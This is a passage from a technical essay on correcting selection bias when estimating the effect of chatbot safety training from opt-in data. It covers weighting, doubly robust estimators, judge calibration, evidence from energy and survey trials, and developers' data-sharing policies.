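- The prompt is unrelated to the unseen traits, which random assignment ensures.
- Neither the prompt nor the act of sharing affects harm. A message about improving mental health support might change what people write, and so might agreeing to share.
- Nobody who would have shared without the prompt refuses because of it. Otherwise the subtraction mixes up different groups.

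Timing makes the third condition hard to meet. If the developer asks after the conversation, the request can't have influenced it, but the model's response may affect who agrees, so the people persuaded under one model may differ from those persuaded under the other. If the developer asks beforehand, the model can't influence who agrees, but the request may influence the conversation.

The remaining 40% of at-risk users share under neither condition, so the prompt provides no direct evidence about them. If training helps them as much as it helps persuaded users, the effect in deployment is −0.57 points. If the benefit keeps shrinking linearly as reluctance increases, training slightly harms them and the overall effect is −0.43 points. A developer who prefers bounds could assume that these users' harm rate was 10% before training and that training does not raise it, which puts the overall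 effect between −0.85 and −0.45 points.

A *selection model* does the extrapolation with an explicit formula. The best-known version is Heckman's, which the example of women's wages introduced. It has one equation for entry and one for the outcome, and allows their unseen influences to be correlated. For people in the data, it implies that

average outcome = b(x, z) + c × λ(p)

Here b(x, z) is the average outcome for everyone with recorded traits z under model x, and p is the probability that people with these traits and this prompt enter the data. The function λ shrinks to zero as p approaches 1, because there is no selection when everyone enters. c measures how strongly the unseen reasons for entry are related to the outcome, and it can differ between the models.

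The prompt changes p while z stays the same, so if the average outcome changes with p, that change reveals c. Without an instrument such as the prompt, p depends only on z, and the model can separate c from b only through the assumed shape of λ, which in Heckman's version comes from the normal distribution. The estimate can then depend heavily on an assumption that the data barely test. Even with an instrument, the model's predictions for people whom no prompt persuades still depend on that shape. This dependence disappears only if some prompt or payment brings in nearly everyone. A developer would also need a version of the model designed for rare, yes-or-no outcomes.

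Subtraction also magnifies chance errors. If the two measured effects have equal and independent standard errors, the standard error for the persuaded group is 2.2 times as large as either one. Survey researchers have randomized payments for the same purpose, and a developer could try larger incentives than a prompt. In the example, the prompt reduces the at-risk conversations that nobody can study from 7% of all use to 4%. If d now stands for the difference between people who never share and people the prompt persuaded, the effect in deployment becomes −0.57 + 0.04d.

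## Estimators and simulation tests

The formulas for transport and recovery assume that a developer knows the harm rate in each kind of conversation and how common each kind is. In practice, the developer has a limited sample and may have recorded dozens of facts about each conversation, or its whole text. Most combinations of those facts occur once or never, so the developer can't measure a harm rate for each. The developer has to estimate the missing rates with statistical models, which add their own errors to any error in the causal graph.

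### Modelling, weighting and combining the two

The developer knows the recorded traits z of N conversations from the deployment population, but knows the outcome Y only for those in the evaluation data (R=1). There are two basic ways to estimate one model's harm rate.

*Outcome modelling* uses the evaluation data to fit a model m(z) that predicts harm from the traits. It then applies that model to everyone and averages:

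(1/N) Σ m(zᵢ)

*Inverse probability weighting*, which appeared earlier with known flagging rates, now needs a fitted model p(z) of the chance of entering the data:

(1/N) Σ Rᵢ Yᵢ / p(zᵢ)

Repeating either calculation for the other model and subtracting the two results gives the effect of training. If a coin flip determines which model answers, p(z) must be the chance of both entering the data and getting the model being evaluated.

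Suppose the old model answers 10,000 conversations in the invented opt-in example. Users share 7,200 ordinary conversations, 72 of them harmful, and 300 at-risk ones, 30 of them harmful. Outcome modelling is the transport formula here and gives 1.9%, as before. Weighting divides each harmful count by that group's sharing rate, which gives (72/0.8 + 30/0.3) / 10,000, also 1.9%. The two methods always agree when there is a single yes-or-no trait, but they give different results when there are many traits and the developer has to simplify.

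A *doubly robust* estimator combines them:

(1/N) Σ [ m(zᵢ) + Rᵢ (Yᵢ − m(zᵢ)) / p(zᵢ) ]

The first term is outcome modelling. The second takes the outcome model's mistakes on the evaluation conversations, weights them to represent deployment, and adds the average mistake back. Suppose a careless developer ignores the kind of conversation, either by predicting 1.36% harm for everyone or by assuming that everyone opts in at 75%:

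| | Correct opt-in rates | 75% assumed for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome model | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1.36% predicted for everyone | 1.9% | 1.36% |

The doubly robust estimate stays correct if only the outcome model or only the opt-in rate is wrong, but large mistakes in both can bring back the uncorrected answer. Smaller mistakes in both do little harm, because the error depends on their product. If the outcome model put harm in at-risk conversations at 9% instead of 10%, outcome modelling would be off by 0.1 points. If the developer put the opt-in rate among at-risk users at 33% instead of 30%, weighting would be off by 0.09 points. With both mistakes, the doubly robust estimate is off by only 0.009 points.

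This protects against fitting the two models badly, but not against traits that nobody recorded. In the second possible world, where people who only hint at distress opt out, the doubly robust estimate is −0.78 points even when a developer gets both m(z) and p(z) exactly right for the recorded kinds of conversation. The true effect is −0.36 points.

### When a few conversations carry the estimate

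Weights become a problem when some kind of user rarely enters the data. The usual warning sign is a low *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted conversations that would give the same precision. The table holds the number of conversations at 10,000 and varies how many at-risk users opt in.

| At-risk users who opt in | At-risk conversations in the data | Weight of each | All conversations in the data | Effective sample size |
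|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 3.3 | 7,500 | 6,857 |
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 7,210 | 899 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 | 7,201 | 99 |

In the middle row, each harmful response among the ten at-risk conversations adds one percentage point to the estimated harm rate. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten is harmful, in which case the estimate is about 0.9% instead of 1.9%. Analysts often cap large weights to reduce this variation. With a cap of 20 and division by the total weight, the estimate would vary less but settle at about 1.2%, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

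A large effective sample size isn't enough either. In the first row, if a coin flip assigns the models, at-risk conversations make up 4% of the data but account for 68% of the variance of the estimated effect.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried to assess new language models without running them, by reweighting an old model's logged responses. They weighted each response by how much more likely the new model was to write it than the old one. For three of the four models they assessed, the effective sample size was below 1% of the actual one. Smoothing the weights raised it to more than 80%, but the method still ranked pairs of models correctly only 47% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

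They give two reasons but could not separate their effects. The computed probabilities of the responses were unreliable, since even an identical copy of the old model had an effective sample size of 26% when it should have had nearly 100%. The logs also contained little of what the new models typically write. Smoothing evens out the weights on the logged responses but can't supply the missing ones. A developer who can run the new model is therefore better off generating fresh responses.

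### Correcting ratings with simulated raters

People also select themselves when they rate responses. Crowdworkers tend to be younger and more educated than the general population, and some quit when the material is distressing. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) built an estimator for both problems. They call the first *covariate shift*, a difference in the mix of raters or content between the sample and the target population, and the second *selection bias*, which occurs when who completes a rating is not random.

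Their extra ingredient is the *persona rating*, which a language model produces when prompted to answer as a person of a given age, gender, race and education. Persona ratings are cheap and available for the target population too, but often inaccurate. The estimator therefore uses them only as one more input to the outcome model:

average over the target of m(w, ŷ) + average over the source of a(w) × (y − m(w, ŷ))

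Here w describes the rater and the content, y is the human rating, and ŷ is the persona rating. The weight a(w) is the ratio of w's frequency in the target to its frequency in the source, divided by the probability that a rater with that w finishes. The weight is zero for raters who did not finish.

The method relies on the recovery conditions set out earlier, with w as the recorded variables. So w must contain every variable that links dropout to the rating or makes ratings differ between the two populations. Positivity must hold for content as well as raters.

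The paper's theorem guarantees correct confidence intervals only if the outcome model and the weights both approach the truth as the data grow, and the product of their errors shrinks faster than 1/√N. The paper describes the result as valid when either one is good enough, which can suggest a weaker requirement. The theorem doesn't cover an outcome model that stays wrong as the data grow, like the one that predicted 1.36% for everyone, even though the estimate was right in that case.

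Guerdan and colleagues tested eight estimators on three datasets. The first was fully synthetic. The second used 1,000 real chatbot conversations from PRISM, with GPT-5 rating helpfulness in place of humans. Users had been asked to raise controversial topics in the source conversations but not in the target ones. The third, DICES, had 300 conversations with 25 human safety ratings each. Each source conversation had one type of harm, and each target conversation had several. The mix of raters shifted from that of DICES towards US census figures.

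The researchers then removed ratings at various rates and ran 40 trials per setting. They made most of the persona ratings by adding controlled errors to the reference ratings. *Coverage* in the table is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true average, so it should be 95%.

| Estimator | PRISM error (1–100 scale) | PRISM coverage | DICES error (1–4 scale) | DICES coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
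| Plain average of human ratings | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Plain average of persona ratings | 10.00 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| Weighting | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Outcome modelling | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| PPI++ | 1.03 | 0% | 0.06 | 1% |
| RePPI | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weights in two steps | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

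Two recent methods, PPI++ and RePPI, use a few human labels to correct many machine predictions, but they assume that labels are missing purely by chance.

Weighting alone was about twenty times worse than no correction on PRISM. The two doubly robust rows differ only in how they obtain the weights. The usual method estimates the population ratio and the completion rate separately and divides one by the other, which magnifies errors in both. The better method fits the quotient in one step. On DICES, the only dataset with real human ratings, this raised coverage from 32% to 86%, which is still short of 95%. A doubly robust formula can therefore have poor coverage if the weights are poorly fitted.

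On the synthetic data, some of the simpler methods did better as more raters dropped out, because the dropouts happened to push the remaining average towards the target. A developer who saw only that the final estimate was close to the target could mistake two biases that cancelled out for a sound method.

All of this concerns the average rating of one system. To estimate the effect of safety training, a developer would have to apply the method to the model before and after training, and an error from how raters react to the new model's style would not cancel out in the difference.

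### Carrying a judge's calibration to a new model

Developers rarely have people read every response. They use a language model as a judge and check it against a smaller set of trusted labels. Landesberg and Narayan studied when such a check on one model's responses still holds for another's. Let J be the judge's score and f(J) the calibrated score, meaning the average trusted label among the old model's responses that got score J. For the new model, the calibrated average is right if and only if

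average of Y − f(J) over the new model's responses = 0

This follows from the definitions, since the left side is the error. The condition is weaker than requiring the trusted label to depend on the score in the same way for both models, because mistakes in opposite directions may cancel.

The condition can fail even when the prompts are identical. For instance, judges often favour long responses, so if training makes a model wordier, its scores may rise with no gain in quality. Landesberg and Narayan therefore propose an audit in which the developer collects perhaps 50 to 200 trusted labels for the new model and tests whether the average difference is zero. If it isn't, the developer should recalibrate or decline to report an absolute level.

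The test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5 supplied the "trusted" labels at about 16 times the cost. The judge was calibrated on Llama 3.3 70B and then audited on four alternatives. An identical copy, a larger Llama model and a version with different standing instructions all passed. A version told to be unhelpful failed because the calibrated judge overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

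None of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value without calibration, but about 95% did when the scores were calibrated and the intervals allowed for uncertainty in the calibration. These figures exclude the unhelpful version, so they describe cases where the condition roughly held. Calibrated scores on fresh responses put pairs of models in the right order 94.4% of the time, compared with 91% for raw scores and 94.1% for a doubly robust version that also used the old logs. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o mini failed the audit when it judged its own work.

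The audit is a good idea, but it has less power for rare harms than for general quality. If 1.12% of the new model's responses are harmful, an average over 200 labels has a standard error of about 0.74 points, nearly the size of the whole effect in the invented example. The audit could be more precise only if the judge's scores already predicted harm well; otherwise, passing it with 200 labels would provide little evidence.

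The audit's result also applies only to the mix of conversations that supplied its labels, as Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge when they recommend separate tests for subgroups. Suppose the calibrated judge overstates the new model's harm by 0.1 percentage points in ordinary conversations and understates it by 2.4 points in at-risk ones. These errors cancel in the opt-in data, which are 96% ordinary, so the audit passes. Because the mix is different in deployment, the judge's harm estimate there would be 0.97% instead of the correct 1.12%.

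Calibrating on flagged conversations is even riskier. Landesberg and Narayan varied the share of positive labels in the calibration set while keeping the test set at about 51%. The calibrated estimate was 0.14 too low when the share was 30% and 0.14 too high when it was 70%. An older correction, which uses the judge's error rates instead of calibrated scores, stayed within 0.007 of the true value on average.

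The reason is Bayes' rule, and the earlier flagging example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly objects to 5% of harmless ones. Among the old model's flagged conversations, 60.8% are harmful, so a developer who calibrated on them would find harm in 97% of the cases where the judge objects and 14% of the cases where it doesn't. Applying those rates to all conversations gives a harm rate of 19.5%, ten times the true 1.9%. The older correction starts from the judge's objection rate across all responses, 6.6%, and computes (6.6% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), which gives 1.9%. It works here because the filter's decision depends only on whether a response is harmful, so the judge's error rates are the same inside and outside the flagged data. When the calibration and test sets did match, the older correction was less precise, with a typical error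 of 0.032 against 0.009 for the other method.

### What more data removes

Suppose the developer runs a coin-toss experiment on 7,500 opted-in conversations and reweights by kind. The estimate of −0.78 has a standard error of 0.35 points, so its 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to −0.1. With 750,000 conversations, the interval shrinks to between −0.85 and −0.71. In the second possible world, where the true effect is −0.36, the small study's interval contains the true effect but the large study's does not, because a larger sample reduces chance error without reducing bias.

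The simulations in *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias*, which had continuous treatments and outcomes, show the same split. Its two-step method, a form of outcome modelling, fits a regression to the selected data and then averages the predictions using unselected data on the other variables. The table gives the average squared error over the whole population for unselected datasets of three sizes.

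| Setting and method | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only, uncorrected regression | 35.19 | 33.42 | 35.07 |
| Selection only, two-step | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Selection and confounding, corrected for selection only | 31.77 | 26.76 | 32.47 |
| Selection and confounding, two-step | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Selection and confounding, two-step with a penalty | 69.91 | 57.16 | 47.85 |

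The rows that use the wrong formula hardly improve with ten times as much data. The last row uses the right formula but fails because its ridge penalty, which stabilizes a regression by shrinking its coefficients, distorts predictions where the selected data are sparse. Over the treatment values in the selected data, the same method's error was only 0.46 at the largest sample size, so a check confined to evaluation data could miss the problem.

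In a further test with an unseen variable, the two-step estimates stayed reliable when the variable influenced only selection. When it also influenced the outcome, they were still biased with 5,000 records, though closer to the truth than the uncorrected regression.

Missing data on a *mediator*, a variable on the path from treatment to outcome, can similarly make estimates worse for one group but not another. Conversation length was a mediator in the earlier example. In *Disparate Effect of Missing Mediators on Transportability of Causal Effects*, Mhasawade and Chunara (2024) simulated a treatment that works partly through a mediator. The indirect effect was the same in two groups, but one group's mediator data were increasingly incomplete. They measured the harm by how much of the variation in the correct weights the available data failed to capture.

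When that share was 10%, the estimated indirect effect in the group with incomplete data was 2.72 (interval 2.62 to 2.81). The interval included zero at shares of 29% and above. At 90%, the estimate was 0.31 (interval −5.20 to 6.51), while the group with complete data still had an estimate of 2.79 and an interval above zero. The 29% threshold is specific to this simulated graph. The printed equations and the text also differ on which group's missingness depends on the mediator, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures.

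Mhasawade and Chunara then used a real experiment, Moving to Opportunity, which gave families in US public housing vouchers to rent elsewhere. The outcome was children's later mental health or substance use, and the mediator was their parents' health. They deleted some of the parental data for African American families and left the data for Latino families complete. With Boston as the target city and half of the African American families' parental data missing, the interval ran from −0.210 to 0.422 for African American families and from 0.159 to 0.161 for Latino families. The first interval includes zero, but this doesn't mean the vouchers had no effect on African American families. A larger sample could restore much of the lost precision because the deletions were random, but not if the missing data had come from parents in poor health who didn't answer.

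### Selection mechanisms that authors choose

In each of these simulations, the researchers knew why data were missing because they had set the rule themselves. This matters most for the strongest-looking results, such as the selection-only test of two-step regression. In that test, a case entered the data only if the treatment and the recorded variable added up to less than −2. Cases with higher totals had no chance of entering, which violates positivity. The method still succeeded because its regression included the same powers of the variables that had generated the data, so it could extrapolate correctly. A chatbot developer doesn't know the equation that generates harm, so they can't be sure of including the right terms.

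Guerdan and colleagues drew more on real data, simulating dropout rates that mirror real ones, such as the 15.4% of DICES raters whom the dataset's creators excluded for failing attention checks. But a realistic rate does not make the reasons for dropping out realistic, and the researchers chose the curve that converted their dropout scores into probabilities. Landesberg and Narayan's main benchmark has no self-selected users, because they drew its prompts at random from the site's English conversations. It tests whether a calibration carries over from one model to another, but not whether it carries over from people who share their conversations to people who don't.

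Simulations are more informative when a method fails. Weighting did badly on PRISM even though the researchers had built the selection themselves, which is a good reason to distrust weighting on similar text data. A success shows only that a method can work if the real reasons for entry resemble the simulated ones. A developer could hide part of its own evaluation data according to several invented rules and see which ones make the estimate wrong. Some of the rules could use traits that the developer withholds from the estimator. The results would still depend on which rules the developer chose. To learn how often real people's reasons match one of those rules, the developer would need cases where people selected themselves and somebody measured the outcome for everyone anyway.

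## Tests in other fields where the true answer was known

Tests against a known answer are rare, because anyone who has the outcome for everybody has little reason to estimate it from a sample. A few exist outside AI. An energy-saving programme kept running new trials as it spread, so researchers could check predictions from the early trials against later results. In Norway, researchers could look up official records on people who did not answer a survey.

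### Adjusted estimates that missed

Opower, an American company, mailed households letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggesting ways to save. Electric utilities paid for the programme and nearly always ran it as a randomized trial. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) used records on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average saving at the next 101. Each of those 101 sites ran its own trial, so the true saving was known.

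Allcott started with twelve characteristics of households and their neighbourhoods. The final adjustment used the four that clearly changed the size of the saving: energy use relative to neighbours, electric heating, floor area and having a pool.

| Average saving at the 101 later sites | % of electricity use | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.26 | |
| Predicted from the first ten sites, unadjusted | 1.67 | +0.4 |
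| Predicted with a linear model | 1.92 | +0.7 |
| Predicted by reweighting | 1.66 | +0.4 |

Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than others and were more common at later sites, so the linear model raised the prediction when it should have lowered it. Across sites, predicted savings weren't correlated with actual savings.

Selection occurred mainly among utilities, since households received the letters by default and only about 0.6% of recipients opted out in the first year. Utilities that adopted early served richer and more environmentally minded customers, who responded more, and many started with their heaviest users. For-profit utilities mostly joined later, and their customers responded less. Comparing households within a utility can't measure the effect of its ownership, because they all share the same owner. Of the 101 later sites, 61 had utilities with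 traits outside the range of the first ten, which violates positivity. Chatbot developers may have the same problem with business accounts, where one decision by an employer can exclude thousands of users.

Randomization is still useful. When Allcott ignored the control groups and compared electricity use before and after the letters started, the estimated effect for the first ten sites was 2.92%, although their true average was 1.67%. That error is about three times the error from extrapolating the trial results to later sites.

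Opower could be an unlucky case, so a test with many experiments is useful. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, used two projects in which laboratories had repeated the same social science experiments in different places, totaling 680 studies at 65 sites. For every pair of sites that had tested the same hypothesis, they adjusted the result from one site for traits such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology, then compared it with the result at the other.

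Two standard adjustment methods, one of them doubly robust, produced 95% prediction intervals that missed the target site's result more than 5% of the time. These intervals sometimes missed it more often than unadjusted ones did, because they understated the remaining uncertainty. The adjusted estimates weren't reliably closer to the target site's result either.

Jin and colleagues divide the difference between two sites' effects into a part due to recorded traits and a part that remains among people with the same recorded traits. Adjusting for recorded traits removes only the first part, so it can increase the difference if the two parts have opposite signs. In the second possible world described earlier, where people who only hint at distress opt out, reweighting by kind of conversation increases the error from 0.07 points to 0.42.

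Results from other fields are mixed. Jin and colleagues cite a set of welfare-to-work experiments in which recorded traits explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites. In another project they cite, adjusted estimates were unbiased when averaged over many sites, but they note that errors at individual sites could still have been large. A developer has only one deployment population, so it can't rely on errors averaging out.

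The closest match to opting in is a Norwegian survey about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown, described in *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021). Statistics Norway invited a random sample of adults in April 2020 and offered some of them, chosen at random, a chance to win a prepaid card worth about $110 if they took part. It could link everyone it invited, including the half who never answered, to official records of earnings and employment.

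| | Everyone | Participants with no incentive | Participants with the highest incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who took part | | 45.7% | 51.6% |
| Monthly earnings before lockdown | $3,096 | $3,666 | about $4,030 |
| Employed before lockdown | 57% | 63% | 68% |
| Lost their job | 9.1% | 7.9% | 11.2% |

After the lockdown began, employment was seven percentage points below its known earlier rate of 57%. But 58% of participants with the highest incentives had a job, so a policymaker who compared that figure with the earlier rate would have concluded that employment was steady.

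Reweighting didn't remove this bias. In the high-incentive group, the rate of job loss was 2.1 points too high before adjustment and 4.6 points too high after Dutz and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, schooling and immigration status. Adjusting for the characteristics of people's municipalities changed little. Substantial bias also remained when they adjusted for recorded traits with machine learning and other methods.

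These are errors in averages, like errors in a harm rate, so they could partly cancel out of an estimated effect. Still, the survey gives a strong reason not to assume that a few demographic variables account for who takes part.

### Unadjusted estimates that were right

Other unrepresentative samples have given good answers with no adjustment. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, reanalysed 27 pairs of survey experiments, most of which tested how a message changed people's attitudes. In each pair, the original experiment used a representative sample of US adults, and the repeat used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Earlier work had found that the average effects in the two samples were usually close, and Coppock and colleagues wanted to know why.

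The effects may have been much the same for everybody, or they may have varied for reasons unrelated to who works on Mechanical Turk. If they varied, a group that responded unusually strongly in the national sample should also have done so in the repeat of the same experiment. This mostly didn't happen. The effects for groups such as men, Republicans and people over 60 clustered around each experiment's average, so Coppock and colleagues favour the explanation that the effects were much the same for everybody.

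Of 393 comparisons between the same group in the two samples, 59 (15%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 5%, although the comparisons overlap because each respondent belongs to several groups. The two samples never showed significant effects in opposite directions.

This evidence is weaker for small subgroups than it looks. Coppock and colleagues acknowledge that many groups were small and that they had to use coarse categories, such as white and nonwhite. *Errata On Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)* reports that the analyses used 69,599 observations, rather than the total of 101,745 given in the paper, but the correction changes none of the estimates. *Treatment interactions can be hard to estimate from data* (2019), a blog post responding to the paper, argues against calling variation in effects rare, because all effects vary and the question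 is by how much.

The effect of safety training probably varies a lot between conversations. A message might shift anybody's opinion a little, but training can't reduce harm in a conversation where the old model would have caused none. OpenAI's October 2025 update also helped far more with some topics than with others. A developer shouldn't expect the agreement found in these survey experiments unless its own data show similar effects across many kinds of conversation, including rare ones.

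### What separates the successes from the failures

The covariance formula from the first section can be rewritten to show what determines the error:

SATE − PATE = ρ × σ × √((1 − p)/p)

Here p is the share of the population in the data, σ is the standard deviation of the effect across the population, and ρ is the correlation between being in the data and the size of the effect. When the error is in an average outcome, σ and ρ refer to the outcome instead.

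σ was small in the survey experiments but larger in the Opower trials, where savings varied between sites with a standard deviation of 0.45 points around an average of 1.31. If we treat each site as one unit, a correlation of about 0.25 between joining early and saving more is enough to make the average for the first ten sites roughly 0.36 points higher than the average for all 111.

The Norwegian figures show why a higher participation rate does not guarantee a smaller error. The factor √((1 − p)/p) fell slightly, from 1.09 with no incentive to 0.97 with the highest incentives. But the implied correlation between taking part and having had a job before the lockdown roughly doubled, from 0.11 to 0.23, so the error in the employment rate grew from about 6 percentage points to 11.

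Weighting by recorded traits helps only if participation is less correlated with the outcome among people who share those traits. In Norway, Dutz and colleagues compared people who took part without an incentive with people whom only a high incentive persuaded. They found no significant differences in age, gender, schooling or immigration status. Yet an estimated 32% of the persuaded group had lost their jobs or been furloughed, compared with 3% of the others, a difference that weighting by those four traits could not have revealed.

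Chance can also make a biased method look accurate. The estimated rate of job loss was 1.2 points too low with no incentive and 2.1 points too high with the highest incentives, so some incentive in between might have given the right answer by luck. A developer who checks an adjustment method against only one known answer could be similarly misled. Checks on several outcomes and several kinds of user would be more convincing.

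Jin and colleagues found that the difference left after adjustment was usually no larger than the difference in recorded traits, with both measured in standard deviations. Prediction intervals based on this pattern contained the target result about as often as they should, and they were much narrower than worst-case intervals. A developer can measure the difference in recorded traits, so the pattern would be a convenient basis for choosing the range for a sensitivity analysis.

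This rule is hard to use on opt-in data for two reasons. First, it makes sense when the populations differ in many small, accidental ways, and Jin and colleagues warn against relying on it when the method of recruitment changes, for example from university students to middle-aged people. Opting in is a method of recruitment, so the warning applies here. Second, the rule is too loose for rare outcomes. In the invented example, at-risk conversations make up 4% of the evaluation data and 10% of deployment, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. In a coin-toss experiment on opted-in conversations, 0.31 standard deviations of individual results is about 6.5 percentage points, more than eight times the effect the developer wants to estimate.

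Online products add another problem because people change how they use them. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) draws on a discussion among researchers from universities and companies including Netflix, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper describes a two-week experiment on a coding agent that users have for routine debugging. Users later adopt the agent for moving code between systems, and no reweighting of the experiment can recover the effect on that new task. The paper adds that people who had a bad early experience may not return even after the model improves. These examples are illustrations, and the Opower trials remain better evidence of how much early adopters can differ from everyone else.

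### Auditing a random sample

Random sampling makes ρ zero on average, whatever the unrecorded traits are. Allcott used two sets of sites to predict the average saving across all 111 Opower sites, one drawn at random and the other taken in the order they joined. Given the variation between sites, ten random ones would typically miss the average by about 0.14 points, well under half the error of the first ten to join. Predictions based on joining order came close to the accuracy of random sampling only once all but the last 10 to 30 sites had joined. Adjusting for the utilities' characteristics helped a lot once there were more than about 25 sites, but random sampling was still better.

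The same trade-off applies to a chatbot. Suppose a developer in the invented example samples conversations at random from all use and flips a coin to choose which model answers each one. With about 2,450 conversations per model, the standard error of the estimated effect would be 0.35 points. This equals the selection error in an unadjusted opt-in sample, which stays the same however large that sample is. Sampling at-risk conversations more heavily, then giving them less weight in the analysis to compensate, would reduce the number needed to about 2,000.

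A *shadow evaluation* could further reduce the number of responses needed. As Chou and colleagues explain, a company runs the current model and a candidate on the same live inputs but shows users only the current model's response. If training in the invented example made some harmful responses harmless and never the reverse, about 640 paired responses would give the same precision. The reduction would be much smaller if harm depended mostly on chance, because the two models would often give harmful responses to different inputs.

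Three conditions matter for carrying this design over:

- The developer must measure the outcome for nearly everyone it samples. Statistics Norway's list of people was random, and the survey was still badly biased because half of them didn't answer. Asking a random sample of users for permission to read their conversations would repeat this mistake.
- Every kind of conversation must have a known chance of selection. If contracts or privacy rules exclude business accounts or temporary chats, the audit covers only the remaining users, and the developer needs bounds or further assumptions for the rest.
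- The audit must continue after launch, because an audit from one month can't cover tasks that users discover the next.

The first condition is the hardest to meet. An automated classifier that reports only totals might meet it, if the law and the developer's promises to users allow one. The developer would no longer have to guess who opts in, but it would have to worry about the classifier's mistakes on conversations that no person can check.

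### Randomizing the inducement to take part

If nobody may examine the conversations of users who refuse, a developer can vary how hard it tries to persuade users to opt in. In the Norwegian survey, the agency randomly gave people a 0%, 1%, 5%, 7% or 10% chance of winning the card. In the group with no incentive, 7.5% of participants had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% in the groups with the highest incentives. These percentages should have matched if taking part had nothing to do with the answers, so the survey data were enough to detect the bias without any official records.

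A chatbot developer could run this test by comparing the measured effect of training among users who saw different requests to share their conversations. For each model, the developer would need about 9,400 at-risk conversations with the prompt and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the earlier sharing-prompt example (−6 points against −4.5) at the 5% significance level. Collecting that much data is feasible for a popular chatbot but not for most surveys.

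It is even harder to estimate anything about the people who took part only because of an incentive. In Norway, the highest incentives brought in only an extra 6% of the people invited. The standard error for this group's average monthly earnings was $1,740, compared with $106 for people who took part without an incentive. The group's estimated employment rate before the lockdown was 102%, which is impossible.

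Correcting the bias was much harder than detecting it. Without further assumptions, the survey showed only that between 30% and 83% of Norwegians had a job before the lockdown. Using the random incentives narrowed the range to between 34% and 83%. Dutz and colleagues also tried methods with stronger assumptions, including selection models of the kind Heckman introduced, and got answers that were either imprecise or far from the truth.

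They trace these failures to a mix of "active" nonparticipants, who saw the invitation and declined because the incentive was too small, and "passive" ones, who never saw it. The two groups differed from participants in opposite directions, and incentives and reminder emails changed the mix of participants in opposite ways. This is a problem for any method that ranks people on a single scale of reluctance and extends the trend to those who never take part. The earlier linear extrapolation from persuaded users to people who would never share is one such method.

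Dutz and colleagues built a model that includes both kinds of nonparticipant and uses the random incentives together with the timing of reminders. On the Norwegian data, it gave narrower ranges than the existing methods and estimates closer to the truth. This is promising, but they developed the model after studying why the other methods failed on the same data, so a second survey would be a fairer test.

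*A Survey Selection Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) offers a cheaper method that needs no randomization. It measures how late respondents differ from early ones and extrapolates to people who never respond. The Norwegian results suggest caution here too, because people who respond late after missing an email may be quite different from those who held out for a better offer.

A chatbot's logs can record whether a user saw the request, which is an advantage over an email survey. A developer could therefore separate people who never found the sharing setting from people who refused. The developer could also separately randomize a more prominent request to reach the first group and a reward to persuade the second.

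The inducement must also leave the outcome unchanged. In Norway, 98% of answers about unemployment benefits matched the official records, and that share barely varied with the incentive. Chatbot users who expect a reward for sharing might have extra conversations to earn it, or avoid personal subjects. A developer could check whether the offer changes the number of conversations or the mix of topics among everyone who receives it, including those who decline. It could also limit the offer to past conversations, though, as noted earlier, the model's responses may then affect who agrees to share.

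## Who enters the evaluation data of deployed chatbots

A conversation can enter a developer's evaluation data in four ways: the user has a sharing setting switched on, presses a feedback button, trips a safety filter, or volunteers for a study. Companies mostly present their data policies as rules about training, but the same rules also tend to determine which conversations researchers study. OpenAI's replay study, for instance, included only users who let the company use their data.

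### What the companies' rules let in

The table compares the rules for consumer accounts in OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent setting | On by default | Users choose when they sign up | "Keep activity", which users can turn off |
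| Chats outside the setting | Temporary chats | Incognito chats | Temporary chats |
| What the company may still use when the setting is off | Chats with feedback, some Trusted Access sessions | Chats with feedback, flagged chats | Chats with feedback; reviewers may also read chats for safety |
| How long the company keeps a withheld chat | While it stays in the user's history | 30 days | 72 hours |

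The rules change often. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a comparison of developers' privacy policies, found in 2025 that Google and Meta offered no clear way to opt out. Google's October 2026 notice does describe one, but users who opt out can't connect Gemini to services such as Google Workspace or have it carry out tasks in a remote browser. People who want Gemini to work with their email therefore have to share their data, while people who only chat lose little by opting out. What someone uses Gemini for thus becomes a cause of their entry into the evaluation data.

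When a user rates a response, the company may collect more than that response. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out. Google collects up to the last 24 hours of chats when someone with the setting off sends feedback. The unrated responses are probably less distorted than the rated one, but they still come from users who had a reason to send feedback that day.

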